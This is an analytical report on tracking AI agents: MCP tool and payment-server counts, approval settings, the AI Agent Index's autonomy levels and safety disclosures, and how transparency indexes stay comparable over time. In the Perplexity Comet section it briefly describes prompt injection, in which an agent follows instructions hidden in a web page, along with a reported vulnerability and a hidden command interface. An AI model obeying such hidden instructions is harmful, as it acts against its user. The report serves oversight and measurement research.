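| Servers able to execute payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The rise in action tools reflects what people download rather than what they publish. Only 36% of all tools in the collection are action tools. Stein attributes the rise mainly to software that lets an agent control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Among servers from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%.

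Action tools vary widely in their stakes, since editing a file and sending cryptocurrency both count as actions. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to help with the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the exception, with more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

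The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the number of published tools grew about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment tools multiplied as part of the general growth in tools, not because developers had turned to payments in particular.

Estimates of the share of tools for software work vary widely. Stein put 67% of tools, and 90% of server downloads, in software development and other IT work. Tang and colleagues collected 1,328,233 tools from 17 directories and put only 15% of those they could classify under software development. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, because Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, the web and AI, which would largely fall under Stein's broad IT category. They also drew on several large Chinese directories.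 A tracker that switched from Stein's method to theirs would show a sharp fall in the share of software tools even if the tools themselves had not changed.

### A download is not a use

Download counts are a rough guide to how much tools are used, just as they are for open-weight models. If the shop tests its agent every night on a fresh virtual machine, it could download the same server 365 times a year without the agent ever serving a customer. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what businesses rely on.

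The download counts exclude some popular ways of using MCP, including ready-made connectors in chatbots, copies kept on a company's own network and remote servers, which run on someone else's computers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, compared two snapshots of the official MCP registry, taken 39 days apart in July and August 2026. Servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total, overtaking those available only as local installations. Two snapshots are too few to establish a trend, but if this continues, downloads will cover less and less of what agents do.

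Smithery provides a partial check because it counts uses and includes remote servers. IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads in Stein's sample, so the sample leans somewhat towards programmers.

The 177,436 published tools probably include many that don't work, because Stein counted tools from their descriptions without running them. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once. Of these, 37.5% failed to start and another 13.3% needed login details. The download shares should be less affected, because few people keep installing a broken server.

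A few servers also heavily influence those shares. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI another 13 account for 42.9%. If a server nobody used in 2024 had grown to a tenth of all downloads by 2026, and Claude had wrongly labelled it general-purpose, correcting that label would lower the final share from 50% to 40% and erase the rise. Because the validators often disagreed with Claude on this question, the increase from 41% to 50% is weak evidence of a real change in what developers install. The rise in action tools probably does reflect such a change, because it is much larger and its labels are more reliable.

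Even that trend shows differences between servers rather than changes within them, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If the payment company's server could only read invoices in 2024 and gained a refund tool in 2025, Stein's data would include the refund tool from the start.

The count includes no private tools, so Stein describes the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents. A bank that writes its own server for approving loans, for example, has no reason to publish it.

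### Tools and autonomy

Stein does not claim to measure autonomy and, like Anthropic, treats it as depending on how people set up an agent, not on which tools it has. The shop's refund tool is the same whether staff confirm every refund or none.

MCP lets each application decide whether to ask for the user's approval before a tool runs. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2% wait for approval. In the other 62.8%, the model's request is enough to run any tool that is switched on. For example, ChatMCP shows a dialog box before each call, while NextChat sends the call without asking and logs it. These percentages don't account for how much each application is used, and one very popular product could be used more than hundreds of the others combined.

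The payment figures need particular care for this reason. Stein's scale of "payment autonomy" ranks what a server can do with money, from only showing invoices, to creating payment links, to executing payments through a company such as PayPal or directly on a blockchain. Even with a top-ranked server, the application may still require a person's consent for every transfer the agent makes.

General-purpose tools also make downloads harder to interpret. A refund tool has an obvious purpose, but an agent could use a browser to read the news, order stock or file a tax return, and the download would look the same in each case. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular industries if these tools keep spreading. One suggested remedy is to track published "skills", written workflows for combining tools to do a specific job.

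### Four ways for a government to monitor agents

Stein compares public tool counts with three other sources of evidence that a government could use.

| | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | AI providers' usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Yes | Yes | No, months or a year late | Partly, once use begins |
| Wide coverage | Partly, mainly developers | Partly | Partly, only the firms asked | Yes, if data agreements allow it |
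| Identifies user groups | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers specific regions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly, only public tools | Partly, only what firms announce | Yes, especially if answers are compulsory | Partly, as providers may not see the riskiest uses |
| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, needs access to private data |

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase illustrates the difference in timing. An MCP server for its wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and web scraping would have picked up the company's announcement of a wallet for agents in mid-2025. Surveys had not yet captured such wallets when Stein wrote the paper.

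Stein would start with public tools and web scraping while a government still doesn't know which uses matter, then turn to surveys, interviews and usage data for the uses that look important. This order makes sense because the early methods are cheap, while the later ones require someone's cooperation or a legal power. After a sudden growth in refund tools, for example, a regulator would know to ask retailers about refunds.

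But the comparison has no row for human supervision. Public tools and company announcements can't reliably show whether anyone approves an agent's actions, so a government interested in autonomy would have to reach the second stage. The rating for usage data also seems too high, because much agent activity is hidden from developers.

### The Bank of England

The study was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, within AISI's continuing collaboration with the Bank of England. The Bank operates and oversees payment systems and is coordinating the design of new ones. In a post on the Bank's staff blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Munday (2026) explains that payments by agents could affect how regulators and payment system operators need to adapt.

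The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability told Parliament's Treasury Committee in an April letter that the Bank was working closely with AISI on the risks agents pose to financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She added that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The letter does not mention the tool count, so it is unclear whether the count influenced that request.

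In June, the deputy governor said in *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still carried out the transactions themselves (Breeden, 2026). The 1,578 payment servers might give a very different impression, but developers may publish payment tools long before shoppers trust an agent with their money. At this stage, the server count would look the same whether it was an early sign of agents making payments or a false alarm.

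The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already survey financial firms about their use of AI every two years, and the fourth edition was due in 2026. The Bank could use the survey to ask banks how often agents start payments and who confirms them. Because it covers financial firms, the survey would miss a shop that gives its agent a cryptocurrency wallet.

### No second count so far

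AISI has a clear reason to repeat the study, because its Societal Resilience team is responsible for monitoring how people deploy advanced AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists "building monitoring systems" among the team's tasks. But the institute's public dashboard of tool downloads ends in February 2026, and its list of publications showed no update by late October. Neither the paper nor the institute's summary includes a commitment to another round or mentions money for a permanent monitor.

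Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, tracked 33,319 MCP projects on GitHub and found that growth peaked in March 2026. Stein's data end a month earlier, so extending Stein's curves would miss the peak. The larger count by Tang and colleagues can't replace the missing data because it groups tools by function, not by whether they read, reason or act.

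Repeating the count should be fairly easy, because the sources are public and Stein published the instructions given to Claude. Anyone repeating it would need to label old and new tools with the same model, and report remote servers separately so that they don't distort the comparison with earlier downloads. Stein warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them, since nobody would have to publish or download those.

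## The AI Agent Index

A product's documentation often says whether it asks for approval before using a tool, which download counts cannot show. Staufer and colleagues collected this documentation for 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. Because they recorded the same information about every product, they could compare rivals such as Claude Code and Codex, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can do with its own records.

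### From 95 candidates to 30 products

Staufer and colleagues began by asking chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name the most significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They consulted two experts on Chinese AI and checked the list against other databases. Each product then had to meet criteria for agency, impact and practicality as of 31 December 2025.

To pass the agency test, a product had to meet all four criteria. It had to reach at least level 2 on the five-level scale, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things on a computer, and handle new, loosely specified tasks. The impact test required only one of three qualifications: 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer in a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The practicality test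 required a product to be open to the public, usable without engineering skills and suitable for general tasks.

The online shop's complaints agent would fail the last test because nobody outside the shop can use it. GitHub Copilot failed the same test as a pure coding tool, but Claude Code passed because it can do other kinds of work by writing and running code. A little-used product can pass the impact test if its developer is large enough. The index's percentages therefore describe 30 prominent products and are not weighted by use.

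Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields per product, or 1,350 in total. Each took responsibility for certain fields across all products, which helps keep the judgements consistent. They read documentation, watched demonstrations and opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements, under 3% of the fields, by discussion. But people are more likely to agree when they check an existing answer than when they answer blind, as the people who validated Claude's labels in Stein's study did.

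On 12 December 2025, the team sent companies their draft entries and gave them about four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and only four companies made substantive comments. The holidays may partly explain the low response rate. Most entries therefore rest on the annotators' reading alone, and a company's failure to object is weak evidence that its entry is correct.

### Levels by type of product

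The index contains 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for their own work. Chat products mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because the agent carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next message. Browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5, and users have little opportunity to redirect them once they start. Enterprise platforms operate at levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs an agent, but at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running, because a new email or a database change can trigger it with nobody present.

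Suppose the online shop builds its complaints agent on Breeze, an enterprise platform from the software company HubSpot. An employee fills in a template and decides which actions need approval. If the shop keeps the default, staff must approve every action, including each change to a customer's record. But if the shop has each new complaint start the agent automatically, the agent can work without approval, at level 5. The index's entry for Breeze would be the same either way.

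For platforms like this, the annotators assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so the top of the range shows what a product permits. Claude Code's entry runs from level 1 to level 4 on the five-level scale, because it resembles a simple chatbot when it is only planning but can take many steps unsupervised with auto-approve on. The index can't show where in that range people actually work, though Anthropic's telemetry can.

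The summaries by type are also rough. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both count as chat products, and both reach level 4. The paper's discussion of autonomy groups Browser Use, which automates web browsing, with the browser agents, but the AI Agent Index website lists it under enterprise. There are only five browser agents, so moving one product in or out could change the group's result.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded how users can watch and stop each agent. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others, including Breeze, run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Ten products show users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have reached a limit. Companies that deploy agents may therefore lack the counts that a tracker would need from them.

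### The entry for Perplexity Comet

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry describes a web browser with a built-in agent. The AI company Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025 and advertises it for everything "from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries". According to the entry, the agent acts through the browser, the window is tinted while the agent works, and a sidebar shows its reasoning and each action.

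The autonomy field lists Comet at levels 4 to 5. The annotator noted that users have hardly any chance to take over or give feedback, but could not tell which level applied because they never reached a point where Comet asked for approval. Suppose an employee of the online shop tells Comet to reorder packaging. A level 4 agent would ask before paying the supplier, while a level 5 agent would pay without asking.

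The next field, on which actions require approval, is marked "Not applicable", which the team's own rules reserve for fields that are irrelevant to a product. Approval of payments is clearly relevant to a browser that buys groceries, so "unsure" would have been a better answer. Staufer and colleagues leave out the uncertainty in the paper, where they contrast Comet with ChatGPT Agent, which requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, and write that Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated". They seem to have concluded that Comet never asks for approval because an annotator didn't encounter a request.

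The entry and the paper also describe user control differently. According to the entry, users can pause or stop Comet at any time, while the paper describes it as having no means for user involvement during a task. Both can be true if "involvement" means steering the agent, since a user might be able to stop Comet but not redirect it. A reader of only one could easily misjudge how much control users have.

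Half of the entry's eight safety fields are empty. The annotators found no internal safety results, third-party tests, benchmark scores or description of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. They did find measures against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page as if they came from its user. They also found that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had discovered such a vulnerability in Comet. Other researchers had raised concerns about a hidden interface through which Comet could run commands on the user's computer.

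None of the AI Agent Index's 45 fields would show how many people use Comet's agent, how long it runs or how often someone stops it. The field for the product's users lists only "end users, enterprises".

Websites can't easily fill this gap because they often can't recognise an agent. Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet connection, and the annotators found no published identifier for them. Six of the 30 products look much like an ordinary Chrome browser to websites. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. If every agent did this, the online shop could count agents' orders without asking AI companies for data, but it still couldn't tell whether a person had approved them.

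### Empty fields and what they mean

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 products. Twenty-five products had no published internal safety results, and only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party testing. Developers disclosed more about performance, reporting capability benchmark scores for nine products.

The paper lists four products with an agent-specific system card, a developer's report on a system's tests and risks: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four may be too high. Claude Code's entry cites the system card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a Google model and does not appear by name on the website's list of 30 products. Elsewhere, the paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two systems with a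 dedicated card. Whether the right number is two or four, very few developers publish tests of the product people use, with its tools and permission settings, rather than of the model inside it.

A company with an empty field may still have done what the field covers, because the annotators wrote "none found" when they could find no public information. They wrote "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the methods nor the results. If HubSpot had not disclosed the test, the entry would have read "none found". HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists three security frameworks that the company uses, including two from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, but has no information about how the agent performed.

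The same caution applies to Chinese products. Only one of the five had a documented safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues note that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly. If ten companies released test results they already had, the index would have fewer empty fields, but no product would be safer. Repeating these counts over time would be a useful way to track openness but a poor substitute for tracking safety.

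The counts have also changed since publication. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put the number of empty fields at 198 out of 1,350. The revised paper puts it at 227. Both figures describe products as of the same date, so the extra 29 must come from corrections or a different way of counting. A change of that size between two editions of the index would therefore be weak evidence that companies had become more secretive.

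The university's announcement also ranked browser agents as the least transparent type, with 64% of safety fields empty against 63% for enterprise agents. The labels appear to be swapped. The 64% figure is 67 of 104 fields, which matches 13 enterprise products with eight safety fields each, whereas five browser agents would have only 40 fields. The revised paper repeats the apparent mistake in a caption. In any case, a difference of one or two points between such small groups is weak evidence for a ranking.

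### Are autonomy levels rising?

The index's website claims that releases of agents are accelerating and that autonomy levels are "rising in parallel". The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains this by noting that 24 of the 30 products came out or received major updates in 2024 or 2025, that browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5, and that enterprise agents move to higher levels once deployed. Only the first of these facts concerns change over the years. The other two compare types of product or stages of deployment at a single date.

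The index includes release dates, so someone could check whether newer products have higher autonomy levels, but the result would be hard to interpret. Each entry describes a product as it was in December 2025, so a chatbot that launched years ago and gained an agent last autumn would count as an old product with a high level. The index also leaves out agents that their developers had withdrawn by then and, because its minimum is level 2, new products with very low autonomy.

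The best support for the claim is that enterprise platforms generally came later than chat agents and can run at higher levels of autonomy. The products on sale have therefore probably become more autonomous, but use may not have shifted as much. Suppose ten chat products have a top level of 3, and then five browser agents arrive with a top level of 5. If we treat the levels as ordinary numbers, the average top level rises from 3 to about 3.7, although no existing product has changed. If the browser agents handle only 2% of all tasks, the average weighted by tasks is 3.04.

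The figure of 24 out of 30 partly reflects how the team searched. Among other things, they asked chatbots which major new agents had come to market in 2024 and 2025, so the list of candidates was bound to lean towards recent ones. Counting major updates as well as launches raises the figure further. There is plenty of other evidence that companies were releasing more agents in 2025, including the growth in public tools, but this figure adds little to it.

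In the university's announcement, Staufer said that agents "are getting more autonomous", though the paper does not claim that levels are rising. Staufer may well be right, but the 2025 edition can't show a rise without an earlier measurement to compare with.

### The 2024 edition

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), documented 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. It contains no scores on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which had not yet been published. Staufer and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call their later edition "a revision rather than a reiteration". They kept nine fields unchanged, adapted 16 from earlier ones, added 16 and deleted eight.

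The selection criteria changed too. The first edition accepted research projects and specialised agents, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* for 2024 lists robotics and research as well as software among that edition's categories. Iyer (2025) gives the main results in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, and several look easy to compare with the new ones.

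| Measure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Why the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 67 | 30 | The new criteria are much narrower |
| Systems with a safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) | The new criteria favour large, well-known companies |
| Systems from US developers | 45 (67%) | 21 (70%) | The first edition used only English-language sources |
| Response rate from developers | 36% | 23% | The first team approached developers mainly to fill gaps |

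A change in which systems were included could explain some or all of the increase in safety policies, so this row is the easiest to misread as evidence that developers became far more responsible in a year. About 18 of the 67 systems in the first edition came from universities, which seldom have a corporate safety policy. If all 13 policies belonged to companies, leaving out the universities would raise the share from 19% to 27% with no change in anyone's behaviour. Selecting companies worth over $1 billion would probably raise it again, since they can afford staff to write such policies. The totals don't show how much of the remaining increase, if any, reflects a change in behaviour.

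Comparisons within an edition are more reliable than comparisons between editions, because they cover the same set of products. In the first edition, 47 systems had public documentation, but only 13 had a safety policy and five had published safety evaluations. In the second, developers reported capability benchmarks for nine products and disclosed internal safety results for five. In both years, developers published more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were. The two editions can't show whether this gap grew or shrank, because they used different fields and covered different products.

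Readers could also fairly compare the entries for a product that appears in both editions on the nine unaltered fields. To compare autonomy, someone would have to assign levels to the older products. That may be feasible, because Casper and colleagues linked to archived copies of web pages that were likely to change. But the annotators would have only what companies had published in 2024, and could no longer open an account and try the product as it was then.

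### Independence without inside access

The index does well on independence. Most of its authors work at universities, and none of them sell the products they assess. The index accuses developers of a weak form of "safety washing", which means publishing reassuring principles while withholding the evidence. Companies can't keep their products out by refusing to cooperate. A small weakness is that the team promised to keep its correspondence with companies confidential, so readers can't see which entries changed at a company's request. Only four companies made substantive comments, so the effect is probably limited.

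The index is independent because it relies on public information, but this also limits its access. It leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, including those inside AI developers, and it includes only the settings and safeguards that companies chose to describe. The companies behind the products don't always see much more. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot may have only a partial view of how customers use the agents they build on Breeze.

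Almost all the products in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with Chinese developers' own models as the main exception, so evaluators inside those three companies could study requests from many products at once. They would still face the problems with API data described earlier. Nine of the products also let customers choose between models from different companies, so one product's activity may be split among several developers.

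Privacy is hardly a concern, since the annotators collected facts about products and none about the people who use them.

Continuity is harder to judge after only two editions. Entries go out of date quickly. The Claude Code entry describes a product that asks permission to edit files and run commands, but Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. The team accepts corrections through an online form, but updating one entry would leave it describing a different month from the other 29. In August, the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition with the same 30 products, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared since. This does not yet suggest a delay, because both earlier editions described products as of 31 December and came out the following February. If the next edition keeps the 2025 criteria and fields, it will allow the first direct comparison of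 autonomy levels between two years.

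## Keeping an independent index going for years

The AI Agent Index changed its criteria between its two editions, so it can't yet show whether agents are becoming more autonomous. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, has had a similar problem over three editions. It scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models (the large general-purpose models that they and others build products on), not on autonomy. Its average score has changed a lot, and its researchers have published enough detail to explain much of the change.

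### Three editions of the transparency index

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, as saying that AI companies were becoming less transparent. Testing this would take repeated measurements, so each edition checks companies against 100 indicators and awards a point for each satisfactory disclosure. One of the original indicators was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays people who prepare training data.

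| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of the evidence | The team's search of public documents | Reports written by the companies | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the team |

In the first edition, the team searched public documents and let companies contest their draft scores. For the second, it asked 19 developers to each write a report covering every indicator, and 14 did. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the 21-point rise in the overall average. Both editions used the same indicators, so most of the rise came from new evidence about the same companies.

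Much of that evidence was new to the public, with companies disclosing previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were fairly easy to make. Several companies, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index drives improvements "in tandem with other interventions". That seems fair, but companies that answer one questionnaire may not answer the next.

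Participation fell from 74% to 30% in 2025, when the team contacted 23 companies and only seven filed reports. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. The team wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic. Microsoft, which had filed in 2024, declined and dropped out of the index.

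### How much of the fall was real

The index's average score fell by 17 points in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the drop as a change in the industry. *MÖVE* (2026), a paper on testing language models for the German public sector, cites the drop and suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. Neither publication accounts for the changes in the index itself.

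*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists changes in indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible causes of the fall in scores, but does not estimate how much each contributed. This can be partly worked out from the published scores.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
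| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in which companies the team scored. The five companies that left averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined averaged 21.5. xAI and Midjourney, which entered with 14 points each, may have been just as secretive a year earlier.

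The last row understates the decline for most companies because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The other five all lost points, and the median change was a loss of six. The row also leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, whose refusal to keep filing reports is itself a form of secrecy.

The remaining fall reflects changes in both company behaviour and the scoring rules. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms. The new rules require a list of the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Other rules became easier to meet. For example, a company now needs to name only its five largest data sources of each type. The new rules are probably stricter overall, but measuring the difference would require scoring the same companies under both sets.

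Direct comparisons are the best evidence that some companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta reported training one model on 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for a later model it gave only the type. I think most of the large companies became somewhat less open, but by much less than 17 points.

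Who writes the report also affects the score. In 2025, reports written by companies averaged 54 points and those written by the index's team averaged 25. To see whether the companies that didn't file reports were simply less open, Wan and colleagues compared six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as a change log. Companies that filed reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5. The much smaller gap suggests that many of the points come from information that companies reveal only when asked.

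Companies could then correct their draft scores, and these corrections raised scores by 9.71 points on average. A company could therefore lose several points just because the employee who used to answer the team's emails had left. The average gain from corrections was larger than the six-point fall among the nine returning companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has kept its criteria steadier. It publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices twice a year. In July, the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition.

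The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts, mostly academics, then give letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert grades every area. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

This method makes small changes in a company's score hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+, and one expert was new to the panel. If four experts each give a company 2.0 in one area and a fifth, stricter expert joins and gives it 1.0, the average for that area falls to 1.8. The overall score, an average of six areas, then falls by 0.03, which is more than OpenAI's shortfall, even though nothing at the company has changed.

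The transparency index is easier to adjust because it records a point or no point for each indicator. A reader who distrusts an indicator can remove it and add up the rest. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence for each indicator but only one grade per area, so a reader can't do the same. This matters for indicators that involve a policy position, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company might lose marks for disagreeing with that policy, even if its safety practices were excellent.

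Companies are also free to ignore the survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five of the nine responded in 2026, but for the first time since the first edition, xAI did not. Answering is itself one of ten indicators in its area, and if the experts weighted those equally, it would directly account for only a sixtieth of the overall grade. The greater loss is the evidence the answers would have provided, for example about how companies protect whistleblowers.

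Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth to seventh place. A news story like this probably puts more pressure on a company than the survey indicator does. But a company that expects a bad grade anyway has little reason to spend staff time answering the survey.

### A tracker that stopped

Some of the institute's evidence on safety research comes from AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it alone, without funding, and hoped to find an institution to host it. According to a September 2025 notice on the site, Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining it and might return or hand it to someone else.

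The notice did not include a reason. Money or doubts about the scores may have played a part. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman had expressed unease about the numbers and described the site as mostly a collection of information. That announcement also introduced a replacement scorecard with the content redone from scratch, so the series had lost continuity even before updates stopped. The project had no organisation behind it to appoint a successor.

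The Future of Life Institute had to add newer research to the list itself, so its record of companies' safety research combines two teams' work. A jump in recorded research after September 2025 could simply mean that the second team searched more thoroughly.

Other small trackers depend on similarly narrow support. Issa Rice built AI Watch, a site that lists people and organisations in AI safety, with money from one private donor. At one point, Rice could spend only one day a week on it. Even larger projects can lose the people who know best how to assess AI companies, because those companies can hire them. Kevin Klyman, one of four equal contributors to the 2025 transparency index, joined Google, a company it grades, in October that year. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had finalised the scores by then, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work.

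| What breaks the series | Example | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The team revises its criteria | The transparency index kept 9 of 100 indicators unchanged | Scoring one edition under both sets of rules |
| A company replaces, merges or renames its product | Mistral's entry switched from an open-weight model to a closed one | Scoring the old and new products together once |
| Staff or volunteers leave | AI Lab Watch had one maintainer | A host institution and several trained annotators |
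| A grant ends | AI Watch relied on one donor | Several multi-year grants that end at different times |
| Companies stop answering | Reports to the transparency index fell from 14 to 7 | A separate score based only on public sources |
| Web pages disappear | A company deletes an old safety policy | Dated copies of every page cited |

### Scoring one edition twice

Statisticians can repair a break in a series by measuring one period with both the old and new methods. Suppose an index averages 50 in its first year and 40 in its second, after the team rewrote the rules. The team then scores the second year again under the old rules and gets 55. Disclosure therefore improved by 5 points, and the new rules lowered the score by 15. Without the second score, readers would conclude that companies had become more secretive.

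From the third year on, the team needs to score companies only under the new rules. If the average under those rules rises from 40 in the second year to 43 in the third, companies have gained 3 points on the new scale. The team could add those 3 points to 55, the second-year average under the old rules, to make one unbroken series, but a point may be harder to earn under the new rules. It is safer to publish separate lines for the old and new scores that overlap in the second year.

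If the team has archived its evidence, it can also score the first year under the new rules. If that score is 38, the improvement between the two years is 2 points instead of 5. Both figures can be correct, because companies may have improved most on questions that the new rules dropped. Publishing both shows how much the finding depends on the choice of questions.

Scoring companies on both old and new indicators is manageable. For the 2025 transparency index, two people independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which took 2,600 judgements. Having both also score the nine returning companies on the 91 old indicators that had changed would have added 1,638 judgements, or 63%. A sample of 30 old indicators would have added only 540, or 21%. The companies' reports covered the new indicators, so the team would also have needed extra evidence for the old ones. It is therefore best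 to plan the overlap before asking companies for information.

An index that relies on expert grades could have each new panel regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets, with the companies' names removed where possible. If the new panel gives the old evidence lower grades, it is stricter than the last one, and readers can take that into account.

### What a lasting index needs

Overlap scoring is needed only when the questions change, so a fixed core of questions would save much of the work. But an index that never changes becomes irrelevant. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said from the start that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology developed. A reasonable compromise is to keep perhaps 20 core questions unchanged for at least five years and revise the rest freely.

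For autonomy, the core fields should describe what a product does without relying on the names of its settings. The question "Is Manual mode the default?" stops being useful when a company renames or replaces the mode. The question "Which actions does the agent take without asking under the default settings?" would have worked before and after Anthropic made auto mode the default. Other core fields could cover whether a program can start the agent with nobody present, whether users can stop it, and whether the developer publishes approval rates.

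That last field would probably be "no" for most companies. On average, companies earned only 25% of the available points for usage data in the 2025 transparency index, and none published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. An outside index can reliably track whether companies publish approval rates, but it can't supply the missing rates.

The team also needs to keep its evidence. Stanford has published all 13 transparency reports from 2025, including those its own team wrote. AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies, similarly includes the full text of the documents, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset. A later annotator can therefore still check a label after a government website changes. The dataset also flags machine-written summaries that no person has reviewed.

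Published annotation rules help different people reach the same answer. Scorers for the transparency index agreed on 89.4% of their initial judgements in 2025, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. Companies can also use the rules to write answers that meet them. The 2025 team gave companies an example answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the examples. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It disclosed valuable facts, including an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build, but some of its gain may come from learning what the scorers wanted.

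AI can reduce the work of maintaining an index, but it can also make scores from different years hard to compare. Wan and colleagues had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude search for evidence on the six companies that did not file reports. On average, it found additional information for 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found for eight. People still had to check its results because some looked relevant but were not. A better search raises scores even if companies publish nothing new, so a team that adopts an agent should also report what its old method would have found.

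Eight authors worked on the 2025 edition for a year, though not necessarily full time, with help from a five-member advisory board. Neither index seems to have published a separate budget. As a rough estimate, if an autonomy index employed three people full time at $150,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $450,000 a year, or $2.25 million over five years. Most of that would pay for skilled reading and correspondence with companies, which are easy to cut when a grant runs short.

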